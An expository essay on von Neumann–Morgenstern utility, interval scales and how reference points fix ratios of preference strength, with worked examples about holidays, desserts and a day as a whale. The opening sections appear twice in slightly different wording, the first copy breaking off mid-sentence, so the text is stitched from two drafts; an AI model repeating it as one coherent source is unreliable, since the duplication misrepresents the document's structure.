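# Utility functions, reference points and the comparison of preference strength across agents

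## Preferences, gambles and utility functions

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome that an agent might face, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The agent is usually a person but can be anything able to deliberate and act. Economists use utility functions to model choice, and philosophers use them to explain what makes someone's preferences coherent. Because of how the numbers are derived from preferences, a score of 10 for one outcome and 5 for another does not show that the agent wants the first twice as much, or that she wants it more than someone else who scores it at 5.

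Economists once took utility to be a quantity of pleasure and supposed that people choose whatever yields more of it. Vilfredo Pareto objected in the 1900s that nobody could measure pleasure accurately, and after him preference became the basic notion, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) recounts. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and then John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), brought back utilities with magnitudes but derived them from preferences, as an index of what the agent prefers and by how much.

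### Ranking outcomes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) starts from weak preference, in which an agent finds Y at least as desirable as X. She is indifferent if she also finds X at least as desirable as Y, and otherwise she strictly prefers Y. Her weak preferences form a preference ordering when they are complete (she can compare any two outcomes) and transitive (if she finds C at least as desirable as B, and B at least as desirable as A, then she finds C at least as desirable as A).

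In the encyclopedia's example, someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and one in Bangkok to one in Amsterdam. An ordinal utility function is any assignment of numbers that preserves this order. For Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff, the numbers could be 1, 2, 3 or 1, 2, 900. With finitely many outcomes, such a function exists exactly when the ordering is complete and transitive, because the outcomes can then be lined up and numbered.

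These numbers represent only the order of the outcomes, so their averages are meaningless. Suppose one option gives an even chance of two outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another gives an even chance of two outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5. Changing the top outcome's number from 5 to 10 preserves the ranking of the four outcomes but raises the second average to 5, above the first. The ranking of outcomes therefore does not determine which of the two options the agent would take.

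### Gambles, axioms and the theorem

Asking the agent about gambles reveals more about her preferences. A gamble, or lottery, is a list of possible outcomes with probabilities that add up to 1, such as a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. A sure outcome is a gamble with a single prize. A prize may itself be a gamble, as in abramdemski's definition in *VNM Theorem*, an article on the rationality forum LessWrong. The agent then considers only the overall probabilities of the final outcomes. *VNM expected utility theory*, an essay on the same forum, adds the conditions that the agent knows the probabilities and doesn't care about the source of the randomness in itself, so the theory doesn't cover someone who enjoys watching a roulette wheel spin.

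Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem (VNM for short) rests on four axioms about preferences between gambles.

1. Completeness. Given any two gambles, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
2. Transitivity. If she finds one gamble at least as good as a second, and the second at least as good as a third, she finds the first at least as good as the third.
3. Continuity. If she ranks B between A and C, then some gamble with A and C as its prizes is exactly as good to her as B for sure.
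4. Independence. Mix each of two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportions. She ranks the two mixtures one way if and only if she ranked the two original gambles that way. (The originals must keep some share of the mixture, or there would be nothing left to rank.)

According to the theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a function u on outcomes such that she always ranks gambles by their expected utility, the sum of each prize's utility times its probability. Such a u is her VNM utility function. The theorem also establishes that u is unique only up to a positive affine transformation, which gives rise to most of the difficulties about strength of preference. The function a·u + b represents the agent equally well for any b and any a greater than 0, and no other function does.

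### How one indifference fixes a number

Set the utility of Amsterdam at 0 and that of Cardiff at 1. Offer the agent Bangkok for sure, or else a gamble that gives Cardiff with probability p and Amsterdam otherwise, and raise p until she is indifferent. Say this happens at p = 3/4. The gamble's expected utility is 3/4 · 1 + 1/4 · 0 = 0.75, so Bangkok must have utility 0.75 too. If the ends had been 1 and 5 instead, Bangkok would have come out at 3/4 · 5 + 1/4 · 1 = 4, which is again three quarters of the way up. In general

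u(B) = (1 − p) · u(A) + p · u(C),

and an agent who was already indifferent at p = 0.05 would have placed Bangkok barely above Amsterdam.

We can assign a number to every other outcome by asking the same question with the worst and best outcomes as the two prizes. We can then use these numbers to work out which of two more complicated gambles the agent should prefer. This agent values Bangkok the same as a 3/4 chance of Cardiff with Amsterdam otherwise, so an even chance of Bangkok or Amsterdam is worth half that, a 0.375 chance of Cardiff. She should therefore prefer a 0.4 chance of Cardiff with Amsterdam otherwise. The proof of the theorem similarly converts every gamble into a chance of the best outcome, then compares the chances.

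The table below gives the expected values of four options under u, under 4u + 1, and under u², which also ranks the three cities correctly.

| Option | u | 4u + 1 | u² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangkok for sure | 0.75 | 4 | 0.5625 |
| 60% Cardiff, 40% Amsterdam | 0.6 | 3.4 | 0.6 |
| 40% Cardiff, 60% Amsterdam | 0.4 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| 50% Bangkok, 50% Amsterdam | 0.375 | 2.5 | 0.28125 |

The first two columns put the options in the same order, and would do so for any other gambles, because the probabilities in a gamble add up to 1 and so the expected value of a·u + b is a times the expected value of u, plus b. Squaring keeps Cardiff above Bangkok above Amsterdam, but it puts the 60% gamble ahead of Bangkok for sure, which is not how this agent would choose. Conversely, any other VNM function u′ for her has the form a·u + b. Call its value at Amsterdam b and its value at Cardiff a + b. Because she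 is indifferent at 3/4, u′(Bangkok) = 1/4 · b + 3/4 · (a + b) = 0.75a + b, which is a·u(Bangkok) + b.

Strict preferences only narrow a utility down to a range. *Utility function*, an article in the online reference work Arbital, describes an agent with utilities of 0 for no ice cream, 5 for vanilla and 8 for chocolate. She prefers vanilla for sure to a 50% chance of chocolate, and a 70% chance of chocolate to vanilla for sure. The article notes that a utility of 8.1 for chocolate would fit those choices just as well, and so would any value between about 7.15 and 10.

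### What goes wrong when an axiom fails

This construction uses all four axioms, and people have disputed each of them. Completeness requires a person to compare every pair of options, but she may be unable to say whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct. Transitivity has to hold for indifference as well as for strict preference. A well-known counterexample in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences has a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. The drinker cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups but can tell the first from the last. People presumably have the same trouble telling a probability of 0.750 from one of 0.751, so measurement by indifference yields a range where the theory assumes a point.

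Continuity guarantees that the indifference point exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory considers the objection that no probability of winning $10 would make up for any risk of death, and replies that people cross the street to pick up a dropped $10 bill. That reply seems right for the $10 bill, but *VNM expected utility theory* gives a harder case, in which an agent who prefers green socks to red ones must, by this axiom, accept some small loss in her chance of immortality to get the green pair. In 1952 Melvin Hausner worked out a theory without the axiom, in which the agent ranks gambles by one expected utility and uses a second only to break ties. She would then have a real preference about socks, but no finite multiple of it would add up to a preference about immortality.

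Independence lets us replace Bangkok, when it is a prize inside a larger gamble, with its equivalent. The axiom must hold in both directions, although the encyclopedia states only one. An agent might consider any chance of Cardiff, however slim, as good as Cardiff for sure, and only the certainty of Amsterdam worse. She never violates the one-way version, but no expected utility function can represent her preferences, because an even chance of Cardiff or Amsterdam would need a utility both halfway between theirs and equal to Cardiff's.

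The best-known trouble for independence comes from the economist Maurice Allais. Picture a hundred tickets, one of which wins. In the first choice, every ticket pays $2,400, or else 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. In the second, 34 tickets pay $2,400, or else 33 pay $2,500, and the remaining tickets pay nothing. Many people take the sure $2,400 in the first choice and go for the $2,500 in the second. After cancelling what the options have in common, the first preference requires

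0.34 · u($2,400) > 0.33 · u($2,500) + 0.01 · u($0),

and the second requires the same inequality the other way round. No numbers satisfy both. Decision theorists still disagree about whether the fault lies with these people or with the axiom, but for measurement the result is the same either way. Someone with these preferences has no VNM utility function, and so there are no VNM utilities from which to read the strength of her preferences.

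### Scales, and which claims mean anything

Temperature is the standard comparison. Someone who puts a hand into three baths and ranks them from cold to hot has an ordinal scale. A Celsius thermometer gives an interval scale, on which differences can be compared but the zero and the size of the degree are conventions. Mass is measured on a ratio scale; *Theory of Measurement* explains that converting grams to pounds changes only the unit, because the zero is fixed. Temperature in kelvins is also on a ratio scale, since it counts from absolute zero. The names of the scales come from the psychologist S. S. Stevens's *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946).

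Under this classification, a claim about a measured quantity is meaningful only if it holds in every equivalent representation. "20 °C is twice as hot as 10 °C" fails this test because the same temperatures are 68 °F and 50 °F. But we can meaningfully say that the difference between 41 °C and 43 °C equals the difference between 27 °C and 29 °C, since both are 3.6 degrees on the Fahrenheit scale.

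*Basic Measurement Theory* holds that the type of scale is a mathematical question, whatever the experimenter's position. The uniqueness clause for VNM utility establishes that the equivalent representations are exactly the functions a·u + b, so the scale is an interval scale. We can now apply the test to everyday claims about utility one at a time.

The statement "A has utility 10" means nothing by itself, because subtracting the same number from every utility leaves all choices unchanged. Subtracting 10 gives A a utility of 0, and subtracting 11 gives it −1. For the same reason, calling an outcome's utility positive means nothing until someone has said what counts as zero.

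"A is twice as good as B" fails too. With utilities of 10 and 5 it looks true, but add 5 to both and the ratio is 1.5, while if one subtracts 5 there is no ratio at all. I suspect

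## Preferences, gambles and utility functions

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome an agent might face, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The agent is usually a person, but can be anything able to deliberate and act. Economists use utility functions to model choice, and philosophers use them to spell out what makes someone's preferences coherent. The way the numbers are derived from preferences limits what we can conclude from them. If an agent's utility function assigns 10 to one outcome and 5 to another, it doesn't follow that she wants the first twice as much, or that she wants it more than someone whose function assigns it 5.

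Economists once treated utility as a quantity of pleasure and assumed that people choose whatever gives them more of it. Vilfredo Pareto objected in 1909 that nobody could accurately measure pleasure, and preference then became the basic notion, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) recounts. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), reintroduced utilities with magnitudes but constructed them from preferences, as an index of what the agent prefers.

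### Ranking outcomes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) starts from weak preference. An agent weakly prefers Y to X if she finds Y at least as desirable as X. If she also weakly prefers X to Y, she is indifferent between them; otherwise, she strictly prefers Y. Her weak preferences form a preference ordering when they are complete (she can compare any two outcomes) and transitive (if she weakly prefers C to B and B to A, she weakly prefers C to A).

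In the encyclopedia's example, someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and one in Bangkok to one in Amsterdam. An ordinal utility function is any assignment of numbers that respects this order. The numbers 1, 2, 3 for Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff would work, and so would 1, 2, 900. With finitely many outcomes, such a function exists exactly when the ordering is complete and transitive, since the outcomes can then be lined up and numbered.

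These numbers represent only the order of the outcomes, so their averages are meaningless. Suppose one option gives an even chance of two outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another gives an even chance of two outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5. Changing the top outcome's number from 5 to 10 preserves the ranking of the four outcomes but raises the second average to 5, above the first. The ranking of outcomes therefore doesn't determine which option the agent would choose.

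### Gambles, axioms and the theorem

We learn more by asking the agent about gambles. A gamble, or lottery, is a list of outcomes with probabilities that add up to 1, such as a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. A sure outcome is a gamble that gives one outcome probability 1. An outcome may also be another gamble, as in abramdemski's definition in *VNM Theorem*, an article on the rationality forum LessWrong. The agent then considers only the overall chances of the final outcomes. *VNM expected utility theory*, an essay on how to interpret the theory, adds the conditions that the agent knows the probabilities and that the source of the randomness doesn't matter to her in itself, so the theory doesn't cover somebody who enjoys watching the wheel spin.

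Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem (VNM for short) rests on four axioms about preferences between gambles.

1. Completeness. Given any two gambles, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
2. Transitivity. If she finds one gamble at least as good as a second, and the second at least as good as a third, she finds the first at least as good as the third.
3. Continuity. If she ranks B between A and C, then some gamble with A and C as its prizes is exactly as good to her as B for sure.
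4. Independence. Mix each of two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportions. She ranks the two mixtures one way if and only if she ranked the two original gambles that way. (The originals must keep some share of the mixture, or there would be nothing left to rank.)

According to the theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a function u on outcomes such that she always ranks gambles by their expected utility, which is the sum of each prize's utility times its probability. Such a u is her VNM utility function. It is unique only up to a positive affine transformation, which means that another function represents her preferences equally well if and only if it has the form a·u + b, where a and b are constants and a is greater than 0. Most of the difficulties about strength of preference start with this limit on uniqueness.

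### How one indifference fixes a number

Set the utility of Amsterdam at 0 and that of Cardiff at 1. Offer the agent Bangkok for sure, or else a gamble that gives Cardiff with probability p and Amsterdam otherwise, and raise p until she is indifferent. Say this happens at p = 3/4. The gamble's expected utility is 3/4 · 1 + 1/4 · 0 = 0.75, so Bangkok must have utility 0.75 too. If the ends had been 1 and 5 instead, Bangkok would have come out at 3/4 · 5 + 1/4 · 1 = 4, which is again three quarters of the way up. In general

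u(B) = (1 − p) · u(A) + p · u(C),

and an agent who was already indifferent at p = 0.05 would have placed Bangkok barely above Amsterdam.

Asking the same question with the worst and best outcomes as the two prizes gives a number for every other outcome. These numbers then settle choices between more complicated gambles. This agent values Bangkok the same as a 0.75 chance of Cardiff, so she values an even chance of Bangkok or Amsterdam the same as a 0.375 chance of Cardiff. She should therefore prefer a 0.4 chance of Cardiff to that gamble. The proof of the theorem works similarly, by converting every gamble into a chance of the best outcome and then comparing the chances.

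The table below gives the expected values of four options under u, 4u + 1 and u². The function u² also ranks the three cities correctly.

| Option | u | 4u + 1 | u² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangkok for sure | 0.75 | 4 | 0.5625 |
| 60% Cardiff, 40% Amsterdam | 0.6 | 3.4 | 0.6 |
| 40% Cardiff, 60% Amsterdam | 0.4 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| 50% Bangkok, 50% Amsterdam | 0.375 | 2.5 | 0.28125 |

The functions u and 4u + 1 rank these options, and any other gambles, in the same order. Because the probabilities in a gamble add up to 1, the expected value of a·u + b is a times the expected value of u, plus b. Squaring u keeps Cardiff above Bangkok above Amsterdam, but it puts the 60% gamble ahead of getting Bangkok for certain, which is not what this agent would choose. Conversely, any other VNM function u′ for her has the form a·u + b. Call its value at Amsterdam b and its value at Cardiff a + b. Since she is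 indifferent at 3/4, u′(Bangkok) = 1/4 · b + 3/4 · (a + b) = 0.75a + b, which is a·u(Bangkok) + b.

Unless an agent is indifferent between two options, her choice only narrows a utility down to a range. *Utility function*, in the online reference work Arbital, describes an agent with utilities of 0 for no ice cream, 5 for vanilla and 8 for chocolate. She prefers vanilla for sure to a 50% chance of chocolate, and a 70% chance of chocolate to vanilla for sure. Any utility for chocolate between about 7.14 and 10 would fit those choices just as well.

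### What goes wrong when an axiom fails

The construction needs all four axioms, and people have disputed each one. Completeness requires a person to be able to compare any two options, but she may be unable to say whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct. Transitivity has to hold for indifference as well as for strict preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences gives a well-known counterexample with a thousand cups of coffee, each containing one more grain of sugar than the last. The drinker cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups but can tell the first from the last. People presumably have the same trouble telling a probability of 0.750 from one of 0.751, so measuring utility by indifference gives a range of values where the theory assumes a single one.

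Without the continuity axiom, an agent might have no indifference point. The axiom implies that a high enough probability of winning $10 can make up for a small enough risk of death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory defends this against the objection that no such trade is acceptable, noting that people cross the street to pick up a dropped $10 bill. That example seems right, but *VNM expected utility theory* gives a harder one, in which an agent who prefers green socks to red ones must accept some small loss in her chance of immortality to get the green pair. In 1952, Melvin Hausner developed a theory without the axiom. His agent can rank gambles by one expected utility and use a second only to break ties. She could then have a real preference about socks, but no finite multiple of it would add up to her preference about immortality.

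The independence axiom lets us replace Bangkok with its equivalent in a larger gamble. The axiom has to hold in both directions, but the encyclopedia states only one. Suppose an agent considers any chance of Cardiff, however slim, as good as Cardiff for sure, and considers only the certainty of Amsterdam worse. She never violates the one-way version, but no expected utility function fits her preferences, because an even chance of Cardiff or Amsterdam would need a utility both halfway between those of the two cities and equal to Cardiff's.

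The best-known trouble for independence comes from the economist Maurice Allais. Picture a draw of one ticket from a hundred. In the first choice, every ticket pays $2,400, or else 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. In the second, 34 tickets pay $2,400, or else 33 pay $2,500, and the remaining tickets pay nothing. Many people take the sure $2,400 in the first choice and go for the $2,500 in the second. Once one cancels what the options have in common, the first preference requires

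0.34 · u($2,400) > 0.33 · u($2,500) + 0.01 · u($0),

and the second requires the same inequality the other way round. No numbers satisfy both. Decision theorists disagree about whether the fault lies with these people or with the axiom, but for measurement it makes no difference. Someone with these preferences has no VNM utility function, and so there are no VNM utilities from which to read the strength of her preferences.

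### Scales, and which claims mean anything

Temperature is the standard comparison. Ranking three baths from cold to hot by touch gives an ordinal scale. A Celsius thermometer gives an interval scale, on which one can compare differences, but the zero and the size of the degree are conventions. *Theory of Measurement* explains that converting grams to pounds changes only the unit, so mass has a ratio scale. Temperature in kelvins does too, because it is measured from absolute zero. The names of the scales go back to the psychologist S. S. Stevens's *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946).

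Under this classification, a claim about a measured quantity is meaningful only if it holds in every equivalent representation. It is not meaningful to say that 20 °C is twice as hot as 10 °C, since the same two temperatures are 68 and 50 on the Fahrenheit scale. But the difference between 41 °C and 43 °C can meaningfully be called equal to the difference between 27 °C and 29 °C, because both are 3.6 degrees Fahrenheit.

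*Basic Measurement Theory* holds that the type of a scale is a mathematical question, whatever the experimenter's position. By the uniqueness clause, the equivalent representations of a VNM utility function u are exactly the functions a·u + b with a > 0, so VNM utility is measured on an interval scale. We can now apply the test to everyday claims about utility, one at a time.

The statement "A has utility 10" has no meaning by itself, because subtracting the same number from every utility changes no choices. Subtracting 10 gives A a utility of 0, and subtracting 11 gives it −1. For the same reason, calling an outcome's utility positive means nothing until someone has said what counts as zero.

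"A is twice as good as B" is not meaningful either. It looks true if the utilities are 10 and 5, but adding 5 to both makes the ratio 1.5, and subtracting 5 from both makes it undefined. The phrase probably sounds sensible in ordinary talk because the speaker has a baseline in mind. Someone who calls chocolate 1.6 times as good as vanilla may well mean that it is 1.6 times as great an improvement on no ice cream, which is a meaningful claim about two differences.

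Replacing u with au + b, where a is positive, doesn't change whether "the gap from A to B is twice the gap from C to D" is true, because subtraction removes b and both gaps are multiplied by a. For the ice-cream eater, the step from vanilla to chocolate is 60% of the step from nothing to vanilla, whether the numbers are 0, 5, 8 or 0, 10, 16. Such a ratio can also be expressed in terms of choices. If the agent prefers A to B and C to D, and the first gap is twice the second, then she is indifferent between a gamble with a 1/3 chance of A and a 2/3 chance of D, and one with a 1/3 chance of B and a 2/3 chance of C.

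### Three meanings of "strength of preference"

A claim that passes the test is a fact about the agent's preferences between gambles. It may also be a fact about how strongly she prefers one thing to another, but that depends on what "strength" means, and people use the word in at least three ways.

Strength of preference may mean the trade-offs a person accepts in gambles. Our traveller would give up a certain trip to Bangkok for a gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam only if the odds of Cardiff were better than three to one. In this sense, she prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam three times as strongly as she prefers Cardiff to Bangkok. VNM utility is defined to measure this kind of strength. As Arbital stresses, she need not have a utility function in her head, only choose as if she had one.

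Or they may mean a direct judgement of difference, with no chance involved. For example, a person might judge the step from nothing to $40 to be as large as the step from $40 to $100. Then $40 lies halfway between nothing and $100 on a scale of her judged differences. The same person might be indifferent between $30 for sure and an even chance of $100 or nothing, which puts $30 halfway on her VNM utility scale. She can give both answers without contradicting herself, and people have long disputed which of the two scales, if either, measures the intensity of her preference.

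The third possibility is that they mean the stakes for her welfare, or how much better her life goes with one outcome than with the other. *VNM expected utility theory* stresses that VNM utility describes decisions, not well-being. It contrasts a group's decision about how much vacation each member gets with its decision about which charity to invest its funds in. A member could care so much about the choice of charity that she would accept long odds to get her way, even though her own life will go on much as before. Her preference is then strong as measured by gambles, and very likely by her own direct judgement too, but the stakes for her welfare are close to zero.

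## How two reference points fix the scale and the ratios

VNM utilities can support the claim that one dessert is twice as good as another only if the speaker measures both desserts from the same third outcome. In this section, strength of preference means the trade-offs that a single agent accepts in gambles.

### A ratio of three outcomes

Take outcomes A, B and X, where the agent is not indifferent between B and X, and define

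R(A,B;X) = (u(A) − u(X)) / (u(B) − u(X)).

Dividing the utility difference from X to A by the utility difference from X to B gives the size of the step from X to A, with the step from X to B as the unit. This ratio is the same for every VNM function that represents the agent's preferences.

We can measure R with one gamble. Suppose an agent prefers chocolate cake to ice cream, and ice cream to going hungry. She is indifferent between ice cream for sure and a gamble that gives cake with probability 0.8 and hunger with probability 0.2. Then

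u(ice cream) = 0.8 · u(cake) + 0.2 · u(hunger),

and subtracting u(hunger) from both sides gives

u(ice cream) − u(hunger) = 0.8 · (u(cake) − u(hunger)).

So R(cake, ice cream; hunger) = 1/0.8 = 1.25. Relative to hunger, cake is 1.25 times as good as ice cream.

The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* takes the same step when it builds a utility function from preferences. It gives one reward utility 0 and a better one utility 1. It then finds the probability x at which the agent is indifferent between the better reward and a gamble that gives a still better prize with probability x and the first reward otherwise. That prize must have utility 1/x. R(A,B;X) is therefore A's utility on the scale that puts X at 0 and B at 1. Choosing those two reference points fixes the utility of every other outcome.

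However the agent ranks the three outcomes, we compare the middle one with a gamble on the other two.

| Her ranking, best first | She is indifferent between | R(A,B;X) |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, X | B, and A with probability p (otherwise X) | 1/p |
| B, A, X | A, and B with probability p (otherwise X) | p |
| A, X, B | X, and A with probability p (otherwise B) | −(1 − p)/p |
| X, A, B | A, and X with probability p (otherwise B) | 1 − p |

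The ratios don't determine the direction of her preferences, because multiplying u by −1 leaves R unchanged. Someone who liked hunger best and cake least could be indifferent between ice cream and the same gamble, and her R would also be 1.25. So we also need at least one plain preference, such as cake over hunger.

### Moving the reference point

On a scale where hunger has utility 0 and cake has utility 1, ice cream has utility 0.8. If the agent is indifferent between a plain meal and a gamble with a 0.6 chance of cake and a 0.4 chance of hunger, the meal has utility 0.6. If she is also indifferent between hunger and a gamble with a 0.9 chance of cake and a 0.1 chance of a grave illness, the illness has utility −9. The table adds three more outcomes and compares cake with ice cream using each as the reference point.

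| X | u(X) | R(cake, ice cream; X) |
|---|---|---|
| Grave illness | −9 | about 1.02 |
| Hunger | 0 | 1.25 |
| Plain meal | 0.6 | 2 |
| Sorbet, exactly as good to her as ice cream | 0.8 | no value |
| Fruit tart | 0.9 | −1 |
| Cake and ice cream together | 1.2 | 0.5 |

Her preference for cake over ice cream is the same in every row. The gap is always 0.2, and we can write the ratio as

R = 1 + 0.2 / (0.8 − u(X)).

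As X gets worse, the denominator grows and R falls towards 1. Compared with a bad enough illness, the two desserts are almost equally good. As X approaches ice cream from below, R grows without limit, and when X is ice cream, R is undefined because the denominator is zero. When X is between ice cream and cake, R is negative because cake is better than X and ice cream is worse. When X is better than both desserts, R compares how far each falls short of it. In this range, a ratio below 1 means that cake is preferred. The 0.5 in the last row, for example, means that cake falls short of having both desserts by half as much as ice cream does.

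By choosing u(X) we can get any value of R except 1. For example, cake is 101 times as good as ice cream if X has utility 0.798. So the question "How many times better is cake?" has no answer until we specify X. Suppose one friend of the agent says cake is twice as good as ice cream, and another says it is 1.25 times as good. They may still agree about every choice she would make, if the first is measuring from a plain meal and the second from an empty stomach.

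The agent's preferences between gambles don't single out hunger over the plain meal as the reference point X. When people talk about desserts, the conversation often makes one X natural, such as getting nothing, so listeners rarely ask which X is meant.

### Converting between reference points

Suppose we know R(A,B;X) and want R(A,B;Y). Use the scale on which X is 0 and B is 1. On it A has utility R(A,B;X), and Y has utility R(Y,B;X). Substituting these into the definition gives

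R(A,B;Y) = (R(A,B;X) − R(Y,B;X)) / (1 − R(Y,B;X)).

With hunger as X, the plain meal as Y and ice cream as B, the first ratio is 1.25 and R(Y,B;X) is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. The formula gives 0.5/0.25 = 2, as in the table. Converting the 1.25 also requires the 0.75, which takes a second gamble to measure. Changing the outcome at the other end of the unit is easier because ratios multiply as long as X stays the same, so R(A,C;X) = R(A,B;X) · R(B,C;X).

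Real answers about gambles are imprecise, and the choice of reference points affects how much the imprecision matters. Suppose the utility of X could be off by 0.05 either way. With hunger as X, the ratio of cake to ice cream then lies between about 1.24 and 1.27. With the plain meal, it lies between 1.8 and 2.33. With a decent pudding at 0.75, where the true ratio is 5, it could be anything from 3 upwards, and at the far end of the range it has no value at all. A small error e in u(X) changes R by roughly

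e · (u(A) − u(B)) / (u(B) − u(X))²,

so halving the unit makes the error about four times as large.

A very distant reference point does not solve the problem. With the grave illness as the reference point, the agent is indifferent at a 0.98 chance of cake. If she can only place that probability between 0.97 and 0.99, R lies between 1.01 and 1.03. Although this range is narrow, only the amount by which R exceeds 1 concerns her preference between the desserts, and that amount is three times as large at the top of the range as at the bottom.

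### Sandwiches, sunny days and a day as a whale

*Pinpointing Utility*, a 2013 essay, uses engineering terms for these conventions. It calls the zero a datum and says a utility should always be stated with its datum and unit. In its main example, a wizard offers to turn someone into a whale for a day. The datum is a normal day, and the unit is the difference between a normal day and a normal day with a tasty sandwich.

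The person is indifferent between the sandwich and a 1/500 chance of the whale-day, with a normal day otherwise. She is also indifferent between the sandwich and a 30% chance of sun instead of the usual rain. Call the utility of the whale-day w and that of a sunny day s. Then

1 = (1/500) · w, so w = 500,

1 = 0.3 · s, so s = 10/3.

The sunny day is worth (10/3)/500 = 1/150 of the whale-day, so she should be indifferent between certain sunshine and a 1/150 chance of being a whale, even though nobody asked her about that gamble. If she says she would want a 1/50 chance, she must change at least one of her three answers, or she has no VNM utility function. According to the essay, utilities are useful because they constrain preferences between gambles in this way.

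If the whale-day is the zero point and the unit stays the same, a normal day has utility −500. *Pinpointing Utility* answers the objection that this condemns her to enormous disutility on ordinary days by pointing out that nobody experiences a utility. The minus sign means only that she prefers the whale-day. The essay also warns that when an unpleasant outcome is used to set the unit, the unit must still be a positive difference, or worse outcomes will get higher numbers.

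In "500 sandwiches better than a normal day", the unit is the difference in utility between two particular days, one without a sandwich and one with. The phrase does not mean that a day with 500 sandwiches would be as good as a day as a whale. A day with 500 sandwiches is a separate outcome, and finding its utility would take another gamble. It may well be worse than a normal day. Even a day with two sandwiches need not have utility 2, since she may not be hungry after the first.

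The same goes for combining different goods. Sun and a sandwich together are worth 1 + 10/3 = 13/3 only if she gains as much from the sandwich on a sunny day as on a rainy one. *Pinpointing Utility* imagines someone who learned as a child that bread in the sun is bad. We can test for this by offering her a coin toss between a sunny day with a sandwich and a normal day, or else a coin toss between a sunny day and a sandwich. She is indifferent exactly when

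u(sun and sandwich) + u(normal day) = u(sun) + u(sandwich),

in which case she should value the sunny day with a sandwich the same as a 13/1500 chance of being a whale, or about 1 in 115. The VNM axioms don't guarantee this, and it can hold when she is hungry and fail when she is full.

A sandwich is a very small unit for measuring the value of a day as a whale. If someone cannot tell probabilities between 0.001 and 0.003 apart, the whale-day is worth anywhere from 333 to 1,000 sandwiches. The essay compares using unsuitable units to reading microkelvin temperatures off a kitchen thermometer. It recommends using the options in the decision itself as reference points, with the worst at 0 and the best at 1, so that no comparison with sandwiches or normal days is needed. In its example, a person in hell must choose between terrible options, one of which is to spend a month roasting in a lake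 of fire as a whale. This option has a utility of 0.999, which means the person is indifferent between it and a gamble with a 0.999 chance of the best option and a 0.001 chance of the worst.

Setting the worst option to 0 and the best to 1 works well within a single decision, but it makes the numbers depend on which options are available. If the worst option is removed from the choice in hell, the lake of fire falls from 0.999 to 0, although the person's preferences have not changed. *Pinpointing Utility* maintains that, on this scale, choosing in hell is just like choosing lunch, and that hell seems more important because in ordinary life decisions compete for the same time, money and energy. But such competition is normal, and someone with an hour to think about either lunch or a job offer needs to know how the gaps in one decision compare with the gaps in the other. Two separate scales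 from 0 to 1 do not contain that information.

### Ratios from separate triples

The same difficulty arises whenever we measure an agent's preferences in pieces. Suppose we know the ratio for hunger, ice cream and cake. We also know that, relative to an evening at home, she finds a concert three times as good as a film. Put hunger, ice cream and cake at 0, 0.8 and 1, and put home, film and concert at 0, 1 and 3. Each triple has its own zero and unit. To join them we have to choose constants m and k, with k positive, and assign

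u(home) = m, u(film) = m + k, u(concert) = m + 3k.

If m = 0, she prefers the concert to cake when k = 1, but prefers ice cream to the concert when k = 0.1. Both functions fit everything we know, so the two ratios don't even determine how she ranks the six outcomes.

Two more answers are enough. Suppose she values an evening at home the same as a 0.5 chance of cake with hunger otherwise, and a film the same as a 0.6 chance. Then m = 0.5 and k = 0.1, so the concert has utility 0.8 and she should be indifferent between it and ice cream. We need n − 2 independent ratios to fix the utilities of n outcomes, because we can choose two of the utilities ourselves. Six outcomes therefore need four ratios, and two separate triples supply two. If the triples had shared one outcome, one more answer would have been enough.

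A convention can supply comparisons that the agent hasn't made. The Alignment Forum post *toy model piece 5 combining partial preferences* deals with comparisons that fall into unlinked classes. The comparisons within each class already have sizes, so only the shift between classes is undetermined, and the post shifts each class until all of them have the same average utility. This gives a single utility function, but it also ranks outcomes that the agent never compared. If we keep k = 1 in the example, the food triple averages 0.6 and the evening triple 4/3, so we would subtract about 0.73 from the utility of each evening. Staying at home then has a utility of −0.73, which ranks it below going hungry. The average depends on which outcomes someone happened to ask about, so it seems a poor guide to what she would choose.

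### Preferences that no finite ratio relates

Every ratio so far has relied on the continuity axiom, which guarantees that the agent has an indifference point. If she violates it, she may have preferences that no gamble can measure.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) describes the clearest case, an outcome so bad that any chance of it, however small, makes a gamble worse than every gamble without it. We can call this outcome ruin. If an agent prefers cake to ice cream, she still prefers ice cream for sure to a gamble on cake and ruin whenever the probability of cake is below 1. At probability 1 the gamble is just cake, which she prefers to ice cream. No probability p makes her indifferent between the gamble and ice cream, so there is no p from which to calculate R(cake, ice cream; ruin). In the grave illness example, R fell towards 1 as X got worse. With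 ruin as X, R would have to equal 1, the same value it has when she is indifferent between two outcomes, so it would not reflect her preference for cake.

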